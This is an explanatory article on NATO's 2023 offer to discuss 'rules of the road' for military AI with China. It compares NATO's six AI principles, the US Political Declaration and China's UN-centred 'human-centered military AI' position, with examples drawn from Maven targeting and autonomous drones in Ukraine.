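# NATO, China and shared standards for responsible military AI

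## Military AI, arms control and NATO's 2023 offer to China

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence analysis to choosing and attacking targets. No treaty deals specifically with it. In April 2023 Jens Stoltenberg, then Secretary General of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), said that the alliance wanted to talk to China about principles for using it responsibly, and perhaps to agree with Beijing on "rules of the road". He made the proposal in one sentence while answering a question from the floor. It raised the question of whether military rivals can share rules for a technology that each is building into its own forces. Governments have since taken up that question at summits, at the United Nations and in talks between Washington and Beijing.

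### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI has roles other than firing weapons. A decision-support system, for example, recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, is probably the best-known one in service. It combines intelligence and data from systems that were not built to work together, and it speeds up finding and approving targets. At a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Pentagon officials said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

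That is roughly 340 targets a day, or about one every four minutes. The rate gives a sense of the pace at which a person "formally decides", but because many people share the work, it doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target. It doesn't measure accuracy either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early US experiments with AI targeting in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the technology arrived, with no sign that AI had reduced it. Those were early tools in a different kind of war, so the finding may not apply to the 2026 system, but it is a reason not to assume that more data means fewer mistakes.

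The same officials also want AI for much more routine work, such as logistics. Stanley said the Pentagon was already good at tactical uses of AI but bad at connecting its supply chains, all the way back to procurement, to prepare for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days. Any rule for "military AI" as a whole would therefore have to cover the supply of spare parts as well as air strikes, and few people think the two need the same rule.

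NATO's communications agency completed the purchase of the alliance's own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). DefenseScoop reported that the alliance acquired the system only six months after outlining the requirement. In June 2026 the agency told NATO's military headquarters that the system had reached full technical operational capability. It connects command systems across the alliance and can run commercial models, including those from France's Mistral and America's Meta, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. NATO, which proposed in 2023 to help write the rules for military AI, has therefore now bought a system that those rules could restrict.

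An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Diplomats at the UN call the lethal kind LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapons systems. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, the youngest a 19-year-old student. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains how Ukrainian experts believe such a drone works. An operator programs it to fly to a place, such as a gas station. It navigates using terrain images stored on board. As it gets close, software trained to recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks, picks the final target. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna through which an operator could have intervened, and none of the half-dozen or so drones flying together was sending radio signals.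 Its onboard computer was a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars.

The drone also missed its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building beside the gas station and exploded there.

The account comes from Ukrainian officials and investigators, who are on one side of the war. However, reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of the same type and photographed the modules inside, and the manufacturer, Nvidia, confirmed what they were. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article. The evidence that Russia is flying such weapons is therefore strong, but somewhat weaker for the last seconds of this flight.

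*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe the three were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop, meaning without a person taking part in the decision to strike. They may not have been the first anywhere. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a still unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near Chasiv Yar around the middle of 2024. Ukraine says openly that it is testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

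This differs little from ordinary practice. Both armies already use machine vision at scale to keep a drone locked on to a target for the last stretch of its flight, after an operator has chosen the target. In Zaporizhzhia, according to the Ukrainian account, the operator chose the gas station and the drone chose the tank. Moving that one decision to the machine is enough to make the Molniya an autonomous weapon under the definition above. A Russian officer could reply that a human chose the target, and much of the later diplomacy depends on whether that is a good reply.

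### A norm, a confidence-building measure, a limit and a treaty

Four terms come up constantly in discussions of what states might agree about such systems, and speakers often use one when they mean another.

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. The closest example comes from cyberspace, where a group of UN experts drew up 11 "voluntary, non-binding norms" for how states use computer networks. Norms do not replace or alter binding obligations but add guidance on responsible behaviour, according to the summary of the UN's position in Digital Watch's *OEWG 2021 report* (2021). A second group of experts left open the possibility of adding binding obligations in future, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE 2021 report*. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), found that diplomats working on cyberspace still confuse voluntary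 expectations with mandatory rules.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misreading between rivals without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024) traces the idea through the Cold War. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which restricted some military activities in international waters and provided for notice of naval exercises. The term entered diplomatic language in 1975, when 35 states at Helsinki agreed to notify one another of major military activities. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* lists similarly modest measures today, such as exchanging information on personnel, major weapons and the location of units.

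An arms-control limit goes further, because the parties agree not to build, deploy or use certain weapons, or to limit their number, and usually agree on a way to check compliance. Officials use "arms control" more loosely. NATO's *Arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation* also counts agreements that only increase transparency. So when someone from NATO speaks of arms control with China, they may mean a cap on warheads or an exchange of information.

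The other three terms describe what states promise, while a binding treaty is a way of making a promise with legal force. States can accept limits without a treaty, since arms control can take the form of a unilateral political commitment, as the EUNPDC, a European network of disarmament institutes, notes in its teaching material. The Open Skies Treaty, by contrast, was binding but set no limits on arms. It required its members to let one another fly over their territory and observe it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had limits, legal force and inspections. Even so, by 2023 NATO's members were complaining that Russia was failing to meet its obligations, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

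Suppose, to illustrate all four, that two rival navies operate armed drones in the same strait. If their governments each declare that a person should approve any attack there, they have the beginnings of a norm. If they promise to warn each other before launching the drones, that is a confidence-building measure. If they agree to keep out any drone that can choose its own targets, that is a limit, and it raises the question of how to identify those drones. They could put any of these promises in a treaty or only in a communiqué.

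Governments have their own reasons for blurring the terms. Puscas found support for confidence-building measures among states that disagree about nearly everything else on autonomous weapons. However, some of them insisted that such measures must not replace a binding instrument, while others treated them as a goal in themselves. One delegation can support a proposal as a first step towards a binding instrument while another supports it as a way to avoid one.

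### What Stoltenberg said on 18 April 2023

NATO is a collective defence alliance of North American and European states, which twelve countries founded by treaty in 1949. It had 31 members when Stoltenberg spoke and has 32 now. It takes every decision by consensus. According to NATO, the North Atlantic Council and the committees below it do not vote, and members consult until all of them can accept the result. The Secretary General helps them reach agreement and can propose and press for decisions, but he cannot commit the members on his own authority. Member states are parties to arms-control treaties, but NATO itself is not a party to any.

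Stoltenberg spoke by video at NATO's annual conference on arms control and weapons of mass destruction, which the United States hosted in Washington. More than 150 people from around 50 countries attended, according to NATO (2023). Most of the speech was about nuclear weapons, particularly Russia's suspension of New START and China's arsenal, which Stoltenberg said might reach 1,500 warheads by 2035. He reminded the audience that arms control agreements "are not made between friends".

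Midway through his remarks, Stoltenberg spoke briefly about new technology. "We cannot simply count and limit the number of algorithms" as one would missiles and warheads, he said, according to NATO's transcript. (Inspectors cannot find copies of a program the way they can find missiles.) He called instead for confidence-building, transparency, verification and compliance "for a new era", and said that NATO wanted to work out a "shared, universal gold standard" for the responsible use of new technologies by armed forces everywhere. He said the alliance had made a start with its own AI strategy and its principles, which are general requirements such as lawfulness and reliability.

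A few paragraphs later the speech did call for engagement with China, but in connection with warheads, and it did not propose any rules on AI with Beijing. Stoltenberg raised that idea afterwards, when Jan Gammelgaard of the Danish foreign ministry observed that it had been difficult to engage China and asked, "maybe concretely, what can we do?" Wendy Sherman, the US Deputy Secretary of State, answered first and spoke of communication and transparency without mentioning AI. Stoltenberg then said that NATO did not regard China as an adversary, that verifiable limits on nuclear arsenals would be in China's own interest, and that talks with Beijing also dealt with the military use of technologies such as AI. He said that NATO had its principles and that the next step would be to engage China on them and "to perhaps agree on some rules of the road for responsible use". He added that his staff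 were in regular contact with their counterparts in Beijing.

In that answer, Stoltenberg asked China for verifiable limits on nuclear weapons, but on AI he asked only for a conversation and, perhaps, some rules. The Japan Times carried a report that went further, opening by saying that NATO "wants to strike a deal with China", although it also quoted his sentence with the "perhaps" intact. NATO's own news summary that day included the gold standard and the general call to engage Beijing but left out the rules of the road.

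The offer lacked detail. It included no draft text and no deadline for producing one. Stoltenberg did not name a negotiating body. He said NATO was ready to engage China both as an alliance and through its individual members, which left open who would negotiate and who would sign. He listed verification among the things new technology called for, but gave no method for checking what either side's software did. He also did not say which uses the rules would cover, so it is unclear whether he had in mind something like Maven, something like the Molniya, or both.

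Of the four kinds of agreement, "rules of the road" sounds most like a norm. The phrase could also cover a confidence-building measure like the 1972 naval agreement, but it did not require a limit or a treaty. Some of this vagueness was surely deliberate, or at least unavoidable, because Stoltenberg was improvising an answer on behalf of 31 governments. They had agreed to the principles, but he cited no decision by them to negotiate with China about AI, and the next step was only his suggestion.

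The positions differ on questions the answer left open. They disagree about whether NATO should negotiate with China at all or leave that to Washington and Beijing, or to the United Nations, and whether the result should be binding. They also disagree about whether the two sides, if they agreed that people must stay in control of force, would mean the same thing by it, and whether either could verify that the other was complying.

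## NATO's position: its own principles as the starting point

The principles Stoltenberg wanted to discuss with Beijing are six short paragraphs in NATO's first AI strategy, which the allies adopted in October 2021. The case for basing a worldwide standard on them is mostly practical. Thirty governments had already agreed on the text by consensus, including some that disagree about much else, such as Turkey, Hungary, France and the United States. Negotiators starting from scratch would probably need years to agree on a new one.

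Supporters can also argue that the principles are less Western than their NATO origin suggests. NATO wrote that they rest on "existing and widely accepted ethical, legal, and policy commitments" and do not replace existing obligations. China is a party to the Geneva Conventions, so on this view it would only be applying rules it already accepts for other weapons to military AI.

A competent army would give up little by adopting NATO's principles. They don't limit the size of arsenals or ban any weapons, and they mostly describe what commanders already want, a system that does its job and stops when told to. NATO and China also each have an interest in the other's systems working properly, because a malfunctioning drone can start a crisis whichever side it belongs to. If China refuses to adopt the principles, the allies still benefit from them, since they need to trust one another's software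 before they connect it.

NATO had other motives for writing principles, according to Herzog and Kunertova's *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024). The alliance had struggled for credibility with private technology companies and wanted to look like an ethical customer. It also wanted to show the world that it meant to shape how governments regulate the technology.

### The six principles applied to real systems

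The allies committed to applying the principles to every type of AI application, from early development to use, so the principles cover payroll software as much as they cover Maven.

The first principle, lawfulness, requires developers and users to follow national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law, "as applicable". Lawyers reviewing a targeting system would have to ask whether soldiers using it can still tell combatants from civilians. For software that ranks officers for promotion, they would look at discrimination law instead. The words "as applicable" matter because allies have joined different treaties, so a weapon can be lawful for one ally and unlawful for another.

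Responsibility and accountability, the second principle, requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. In practice someone has to be able to name the people who answer for a system's design and for each use of it. The text doesn't require a person to approve every strike, and a commander who signs for a whole day of Maven's targets might satisfy it. (What counts as human control is a separate dispute.)

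The third principle is explainability and traceability. Applications must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", which the allies plan to achieve partly through review procedures. A large neural network can't explain its reasoning the way an intelligence analyst can, but an army can keep records, such as the data behind the model, the version in use and what the operator saw on the screen, so that investigators can reconstruct a strike that went wrong. The transparency is for NATO's own people. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, recommends that NATO hide its sensitive AI systems in a "black box" that adversaries can't explain, provided this doesn't erode accountability inside the alliance.

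The fourth principle, reliability, requires each application to have "explicit, well-defined use cases" and to be tested within them for as long as it is in service. A program that predicts when helicopter gearboxes will fail fits this easily, unlike a chatbot that staff officers use for whatever task comes up.

Governability, the fifth principle, covers the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It does not specify that a human must do the deactivating. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, discuss a nearly identical American rule and give the example of space rockets with automatic self-destruct systems, which react faster than people can. No operator could have called off the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, but a drone that aborted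 by itself whenever its software was unsure might satisfy the principle. None of the six principles rules out autonomous weapons as such.

The sixth principle is bias mitigation, which means taking proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in data, development and use. Steene and Jenks explain that the principle is limited to unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. For example, an army short of air-defence officers may build a preference for them into its promotion software. The aim is to minimise bias because nobody can eliminate it entirely. In a targeting system, the worry would be a model that makes more mistakes about some groups of people, or in some places, than others.

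Four of the six principles contain a word like "appropriate" or "applicable". This wording is a large part of why thirty governments could agree, and it would make agreement with China easier too. It also means two armies could run the same system very differently and both report that they comply.

### What changed in 2024

NATO leaders issued a revised AI strategy at their Washington summit in July 2024. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) noted that the alliance had not released the full document and that the official summary gave few details. According to that summary, the six principles were unchanged, and the main new subject was generative AI, which produces text, code, images and audio. NATO considered it vital to use this technology "as soon as possible" where applicable.

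General-purpose models are hard to reconcile with the reliability principle, which calls for well-defined uses, because they are designed to be useful for tasks nobody specified in advance. The summary acknowledges the difference between narrow and multi-purpose AI but doesn't change the principle. The natural solution is to approve each use of a model separately, so that a model approved for summarising supply reports can't be used to suggest targets without further approval.

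The revision also added practical goals, including assessment templates and an alliance-wide system for testing and validating AI. Another goal was a bigger role in shaping norms outside NATO, through partners, international organisations, industry and academia, a list that does not include China. The strategy describes strategic competitors as users of AI whom NATO should watch and who might exploit allied technology. Its public version did not take up Stoltenberg's suggestion, made fifteen months earlier, of talking to Beijing about the principles.

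### The review board, its toolkit and the certificate

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is responsible for turning NATO's principles into practice. Each ally has one nominee on the board, who may come from government, academia, business or civil society. Nikos Loutas, NATO's head of data and AI policy, said the board's purpose is to make sure the principles are not just theoretical, according to Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*.

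The board's main products are a toolkit of checklists and guidance for people who run AI projects, and a certification standard. NATO specified that the standard would be a "process standard", so a certificate would show that a team had followed the right steps in building and checking its system, but not that the system reaches any particular accuracy.

Project owners in NATO's own bodies must periodically assess themselves against the principles, and they will have to comply with the standard once the board issues it. Both the assessment and the standard are optional for allies. Almost all of the alliance's weapons belong to the allies, so the compulsory requirements cover very few weapons. The board also has instructions not to create "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

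The board began work on the certification standard on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). In the 2024 revision, NATO still listed standards among the outcomes it hoped for and admitted that it needed to know more about which testers and certification bodies existed. As of December 2026, no finished standard appears to be public. NATO can move much faster when it chooses to, as it did when it bought Maven.

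Other parts have gone better. NATO's innovation accelerator, DIANA, has a network of more than a hundred accredited test centres, according to Herzog and Kunertova. In August 2025 NATO approved a public version of its Data Quality Framework, guidance on the data AI systems depend on. Some allies also have their own rules. Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main policy on dependable AI in 2024 and followed it in October 2025 with *Laying the Groundwork*, a report from the senior officers responsible for applying it.

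The Pentagon also helped NATO write a version of the American toolkit, matched to the six principles. Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's director of responsible AI, revealed this in autumn 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*, the NATO version is not public. Johnson hoped for reciprocity, in which one ally may not have to repeat another's work certifying a model if their processes match. That is a good reason for allies to align their paperwork, but reciprocity depends on the parties being able to read each other's documents, and an unpublished toolkit gives Beijing little to study or copy.

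### A target-recognition system from design to use

Suppose an allied army wants software that finds armoured vehicles in drone video and marks them on a screen for an operator, who then decides whether to attack.

Reliability and lawfulness matter most at the design stage. The team writes down which vehicles the software should find, in what terrain and light and from what height, and which uses are off limits. It also lists foreseeable harms, such as mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier. The evidence would be this use-case statement, the harms analysis and the start of a legal review. The Pentagon's toolkit contains forms for much of this, including harms analyses, impact assessments and lists of common failures, according to CSIAC's *The DoDs Approach to Responsible AI and the RAI Toolkit* (2024).

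Bias mitigation and traceability apply when the team collects its images. If most of the tanks in the collection are in fields and most of the civilian vehicles are on city streets, the model may classify any large object in a field, such as a tractor, as a tank. A "data card", a short record of where the images came from and what they lack, should reveal the gap. Separate error rates for each terrain, season and type of vehicle would be better evidence. Once the team has trained the model, a "model card" records its version, purpose and known limits, as explainability requires.

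The next step is testing, which depends heavily on the defined use case. Suppose the software correctly marks 95% of armoured vehicles as targets and wrongly marks 1% of civilian ones. In an open battle with 200 armoured vehicles and 50 civilian ones, it would mark 190 armoured vehicles and, on average, 0.5 civilian ones, so nearly every mark would be right. In a town with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones, the same software with the same test scores would mark nine or ten armoured vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so roughly two marks in three would be wrong. A test report therefore shows that the reliability principle has been met only if the tests cover the conditions in which the army will fight.

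Before fielding the system, the army has to satisfy the principles of governability and responsibility. It would need trial records showing that operators broke off attacks in time, including when the radio link was jammed, and a named senior officer's signature on the decision to deploy. Operators also need training, which the army could check by inserting false detections into an exercise and counting how often operators reject them. If they approve nearly everything, their review adds little.

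In combat, lawfulness still applies to each attack. Traceability means keeping the video and a record of what the software marked, who the operator was and how long the operator took to decide. Investigators could then compare the software's marks with what was really there. Reliability covers the software's whole time in service, so the army would also have to retest it after every update and whenever the enemy changed its camouflage.

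The principles give an army a sensible list of things to check, but they don't set the standard a system must meet. One army might accept a system that is wrong two times in three, trusting operators to catch the errors, while another might accept only one error in a hundred. Both could produce every document above. If NATO and China adopted the same six principles, the hard negotiation would be about acceptable error rates.

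### The Political Declaration

The United States presented a similar list to countries outside NATO. It unveiled the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague on 16 February 2023, two months before Stoltenberg spoke. The occasion was the first of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks say it adds no new legal obligations.

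It has ten measures, and several closely follow NATO's principles: legal reviews or similar steps, less unintended bias, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch it off. Others go further by calling for senior officials to oversee systems whose failure would have serious consequences. They also call for armed forces to train users to understand a system's limits and to resist automation bias, the habit of agreeing with the machine without thinking. If a system keeps learning after deployment, armed forces should monitor it to make sure its safety features still work.

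Endorsing states also commit to carry out the measures, publicly state their support for the Declaration, release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and continue discussions. A state's own defence personnel should be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks are explicit that outsiders have no right to do so.

Support for the U.S.-led declaration on military AI grew quickly at first. It had 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023 and 45 besides the United States later that month, according to the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). By the first plenary meeting, in March 2024, the total was 54, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The State Department listed 58 by late November 2024. The endorsers include NATO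 members Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey and Hungary. China did not join, as South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* reported. Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had not joined by early 2024 either, according to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*.

The plenary set up three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The US administration then changed, and Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped in 2025. That October the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI, similar to ones it had supported before, objecting that it could lead to "a global governance regime". In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy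 that limits the use of AI only to "any lawful use". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the administration still talks to allies about coordinating on some harms but opposes working through international bodies on any framework.

The United States does not seem to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, so the Declaration is probably best described as dormant. Some of the practice behind it survives inside the American government. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security keeps responsibility for the use of AI within the chain of command. A Fudan University analysis cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, who sees considerable continuity with the Biden years on that point. The Pentagon also still offers its self-assessment toolkit. Tradewind AI, a site for Pentagon AI purchasing,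 lists it as the "AI Assurance" toolkit, with almost the same description as the "Responsible AI" version. The description no longer includes the phrase "ethical considerations", but it still refers to the department's AI ethical principles.

*Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that competition with China led the United States to "cast aside" many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy. European allies had assumed that the AI weapons they bought from America would keep complying with the shared principles. Now they may have to check this themselves. NATO's version of Maven is also an American product.

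### Whether one alliance can write a universal standard

An obvious objection is that a military alliance can't write rules for the countries it is arming against, and NATO's own documents can be cited to support it. The principles are meant to guide work "in accordance with our values", and the review board's practices are supposed to give the allies an advantage over strategic competitors. Johnson presented the Pentagon's toolkit as a way to promote American values on AI and contrast them with China's approach. A Chinese official who read these texts could reasonably conclude that the standard is part of the competition with China.

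Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, made a related criticism of the Declaration to TheBlaze. He called its supporters "a hodgepodge of nations" and said the countries whose military AI is most worrying were absent.

NATO's defenders can answer that countries outside the alliance have already accepted these ideas. An American official told Breaking Defense in early 2024 that the Declaration's endorsers were "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". They include Bahrain and Singapore, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) mentions Libya and the Dominican Republic. This is evidence that a state needn't belong to NATO to accept such rules, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept them, because few of these countries are building large AI arsenals and none is NATO's rival.

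Their better reply is that many international norms began with a few like-minded states, and that China can accept a standard its rivals wrote. Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to restrict exports of missiles and missile parts. China did not help write the regime's guidelines and has never joined, but in 1992 it promised to observe them.

China made that promise, however, in return for the United States lifting sanctions it had imposed on Chinese companies over missile exports, and the two governments then spent years arguing about whether China was keeping it. The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a less encouraging precedent. A small group of governments also started that treaty, and more than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, all NATO members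 that border Russia, decided to leave it.

A small group can therefore start a norm, but getting a great power to accept it usually takes pressure or something to trade. The United States has more of both than any other ally, but it has stopped trying on military AI. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on through the REAIM summits and take over the Declaration's work of helping other armed forces to use AI responsibly. Many allies seem willing. The *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries as endorsing the latest summit's document, and 24 of them belong to NATO. The eight allies missing from the list include the United States, Poland and all three Baltic states.

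## China's position: rules agreed at the United Nations

China has its own principles for military AI. In December 2021, two months after NATO adopted its principles, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a position paper to a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. It was the first paper of its kind under the convention, as Zhao reported in *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (2021).

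Most of the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is compatible with NATO's six principles. It asks governments to follow humanitarian law, keep weapons under human control, make AI more reliable, train operators and hold people responsible for what the systems do. It also makes two requests that have no counterpart in NATO's principles. Major powers should "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage", and nobody should stretch the idea of national security to keep other countries from developing technology. These two requests and the question of who writes the rules account for most of the difference between the Chinese list and NATO's.

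### The five parts of "human-centered military AI"

Chinese diplomats now call their position "human-centered military AI", or "people-centered" in some translations. The foreign ministry's clearest account of it is a five-part submission to the UN in April 2025, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*. Li Chijiang, deputy head of the ministry's arms-control department, covered the same five parts at the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, according to the ministry's readout in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

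The first part is prudence, which mostly means giving up the pursuit of absolute military advantage. The ministry has not defined "absolute" in either paper. It can hardly mean any lead at all, since some country is always ahead. Chinese writing on nuclear weapons suggests a narrower meaning, a lead large enough for one side to disarm the other. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes Chinese analysts' fear that American AI would find China's land-based launchers and submarines in surveillance data, long-range precision weapons would destroy them, and missile defences improved by AI would intercept whatever China fired back.

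The United States and the Soviet Union once accepted a version of this idea. In 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that neither could expect to escape retaliation. They could count interceptors, but nobody has proposed a way to tell how much surveillance software is too much. The country in the lead would also give up more than any other by accepting the request.

The second part is human control. People must be the "final subject of responsibility", and "relevant weapon systems" must stay under human control. The ministry doesn't explain which systems are relevant. In 2021 it was more specific, because it also wanted efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time", meaning that a person could always stop the weapon. The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had no antenna, would have failed that test. The ministry left the suspension requirement out of its 2025 submission.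 In September 2026 Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that humans must always hold the final power of decision, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). That sounds stricter, but Fu did not explain whether he meant a decision about each strike or about a whole operation. (China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon is a separate matter, and a narrow one.)

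Under the third part, "AI for good", military AI should contribute to peace, comply with humanitarian law and reduce collateral casualties. Li's examples in A Coruña were peacekeeping and humanitarian assistance. This part is probably the least useful of the five, because every armed force believes its weapons contribute to peace.

The fourth part, "agile governance", is more practical. It centres on tiered management, which means stricter rules for riskier systems. Software that predicts demand for spare parts might need only a light check, while software that suggests targets would need long testing and a senior officer's approval. NATO's principles apply to both but leave reviewers to decide how strict to be, so the Chinese list adds something here. However, Beijing has not said in these papers which military systems belong in which tier. It also wants each country to build its own legal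 system according to "national conditions", so two armies could put the same targeting software in different tiers and both be following the principle.

The last part, multilateralism, has changed the most. The 2021 paper does not mention the United Nations by name, although Li Song submitted it at a UN conference. It calls for a "universal international regime" without saying who would run it. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which is mostly about civilian AI. Its only sentence on military AI calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. China sent the text to the UN Secretary-General within a week of the announcement (China, 2023).

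China's language became firmer in November 2025, when the State Council Information Office rejected "attempts to replace the UN platform" in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). This was the government's first standalone white paper on arms control in two decades, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security*. A year later Fu urged the Security Council to support the UN as the "main channel" for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

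China has practical as well as principled reasons to prefer the UN. It has a veto in the Security Council, and many of the developing countries that form the General Assembly's majority share its complaints about access to technology. These advantages don't make its preference insincere, and NATO's members also prefer the forum where they have the most support.

### Whether shared rules would freeze the American lead

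Chinese officials, unlike Chinese commentators, make this argument mostly by talking about access to technology. In the 2023 initiative they claimed "equal rights to develop and use AI" for all countries, whatever their size or social system, and opposed barriers created through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". They almost certainly had American controls on chip exports in mind. Xi returned to the theme in July 2026 and urged countries to oppose placing one country's security above that of others, according to China Military's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026).

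Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper Beijing Daily, was blunter about why China stayed out of the A Coruña declaration. Jin argued that the framework could entrench Western technological dominance and lacked a mechanism to offset the advantages of countries that started early. Jin added that China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems. The ministry's summit readout, which Geopolitechs published alongside Jin's views, gives neither reason.

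The argument has some merit, because identical rules on testing can burden two armies unequally. The leading army already has test ranges, engineers who know how to write the documentation, and data from real wars, so complying might take it only a few extra weeks. The other army has to build all of this before it can deploy its systems. If the leader's government is also blocking sales of advanced chips, the second army falls further behind while it complies. The rules restrict how both armies use AI but leave the leader's models, data and chips untouched, so any gap that existed when they signed will tend to last.

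The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a famous precedent for a rule that fixes a lead in place. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and asked all others to forgo nuclear weapons. In October 2026 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms-control department, called the treaty "the cornerstone" of the nuclear non-proliferation regime, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Beijing can fairly reply that the treaty also commits the five to pursue disarmament and guarantees others the peaceful use of nuclear energy, while Western principles on AI include no such bargain. That reply also suggests that China might want access to technology in exchange for accepting a standard, a trade in which Washington has shown little interest.

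The argument is weaker as an objection to NATO's principles or the Political Declaration, because neither restricts research or exports. The American chip controls apply whether or not China endorses either one. China's 2021 paper also calls for assessment, operator training and control throughout a weapon's life, and those requirements would likewise be easier to meet for whoever is ahead.

The United States and China refused to sign the same text in A Coruña, which Jin described as mostly general principles without binding force. It is hard to see how such a text could do much to erode or preserve the American lead, yet Jin wrote that the United States refused because international rules could erode its lead, and that China refused because the framework could preserve it. Both could be true of different rules, since a ban on some use of AI would hurt the army that was best at it, while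 a restriction on technology transfer would hurt the one trying to catch up. A simpler explanation, which Jin also gives for each country, is that both want to keep their options open.

### Whether a bloc should write rules for everyone

China's other objection is procedural. In the white paper, the government said that rules and codes written by "certain country blocs" cannot replace universal norms and must not become an excuse for sanctions.

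The best argument for agreeing rules at the UN is that the countries they affect would have a say. The UN has 193 members, while NATO has 32. American forces have used AI targeting in Somalia and Iran, and neither country had any say in NATO's principles. A government whose country might be attacked with a weapon may have different priorities from one that operates it. For example, it may care less about whether the software's owner can trace an error afterwards and more about whether anyone will pay compensation.

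China has some historical reason to worry about sanctions, since it accepted the West's missile-export guidelines to get American sanctions lifted. A Chinese official who remembers this could expect a voluntary standard for "responsible" AI to become a test that Chinese companies must pass before they can buy or sell abroad.

According to Xinhua, Fu also argued in his September speech that exclusive "small circles" would split technical standards and leave countries with incompatible systems, which would itself endanger security. The same problem could arise between two navies that want to warn each other about their drones. They need a common way to identify a drone, and they won't have one if each belongs to a group with its own standard.

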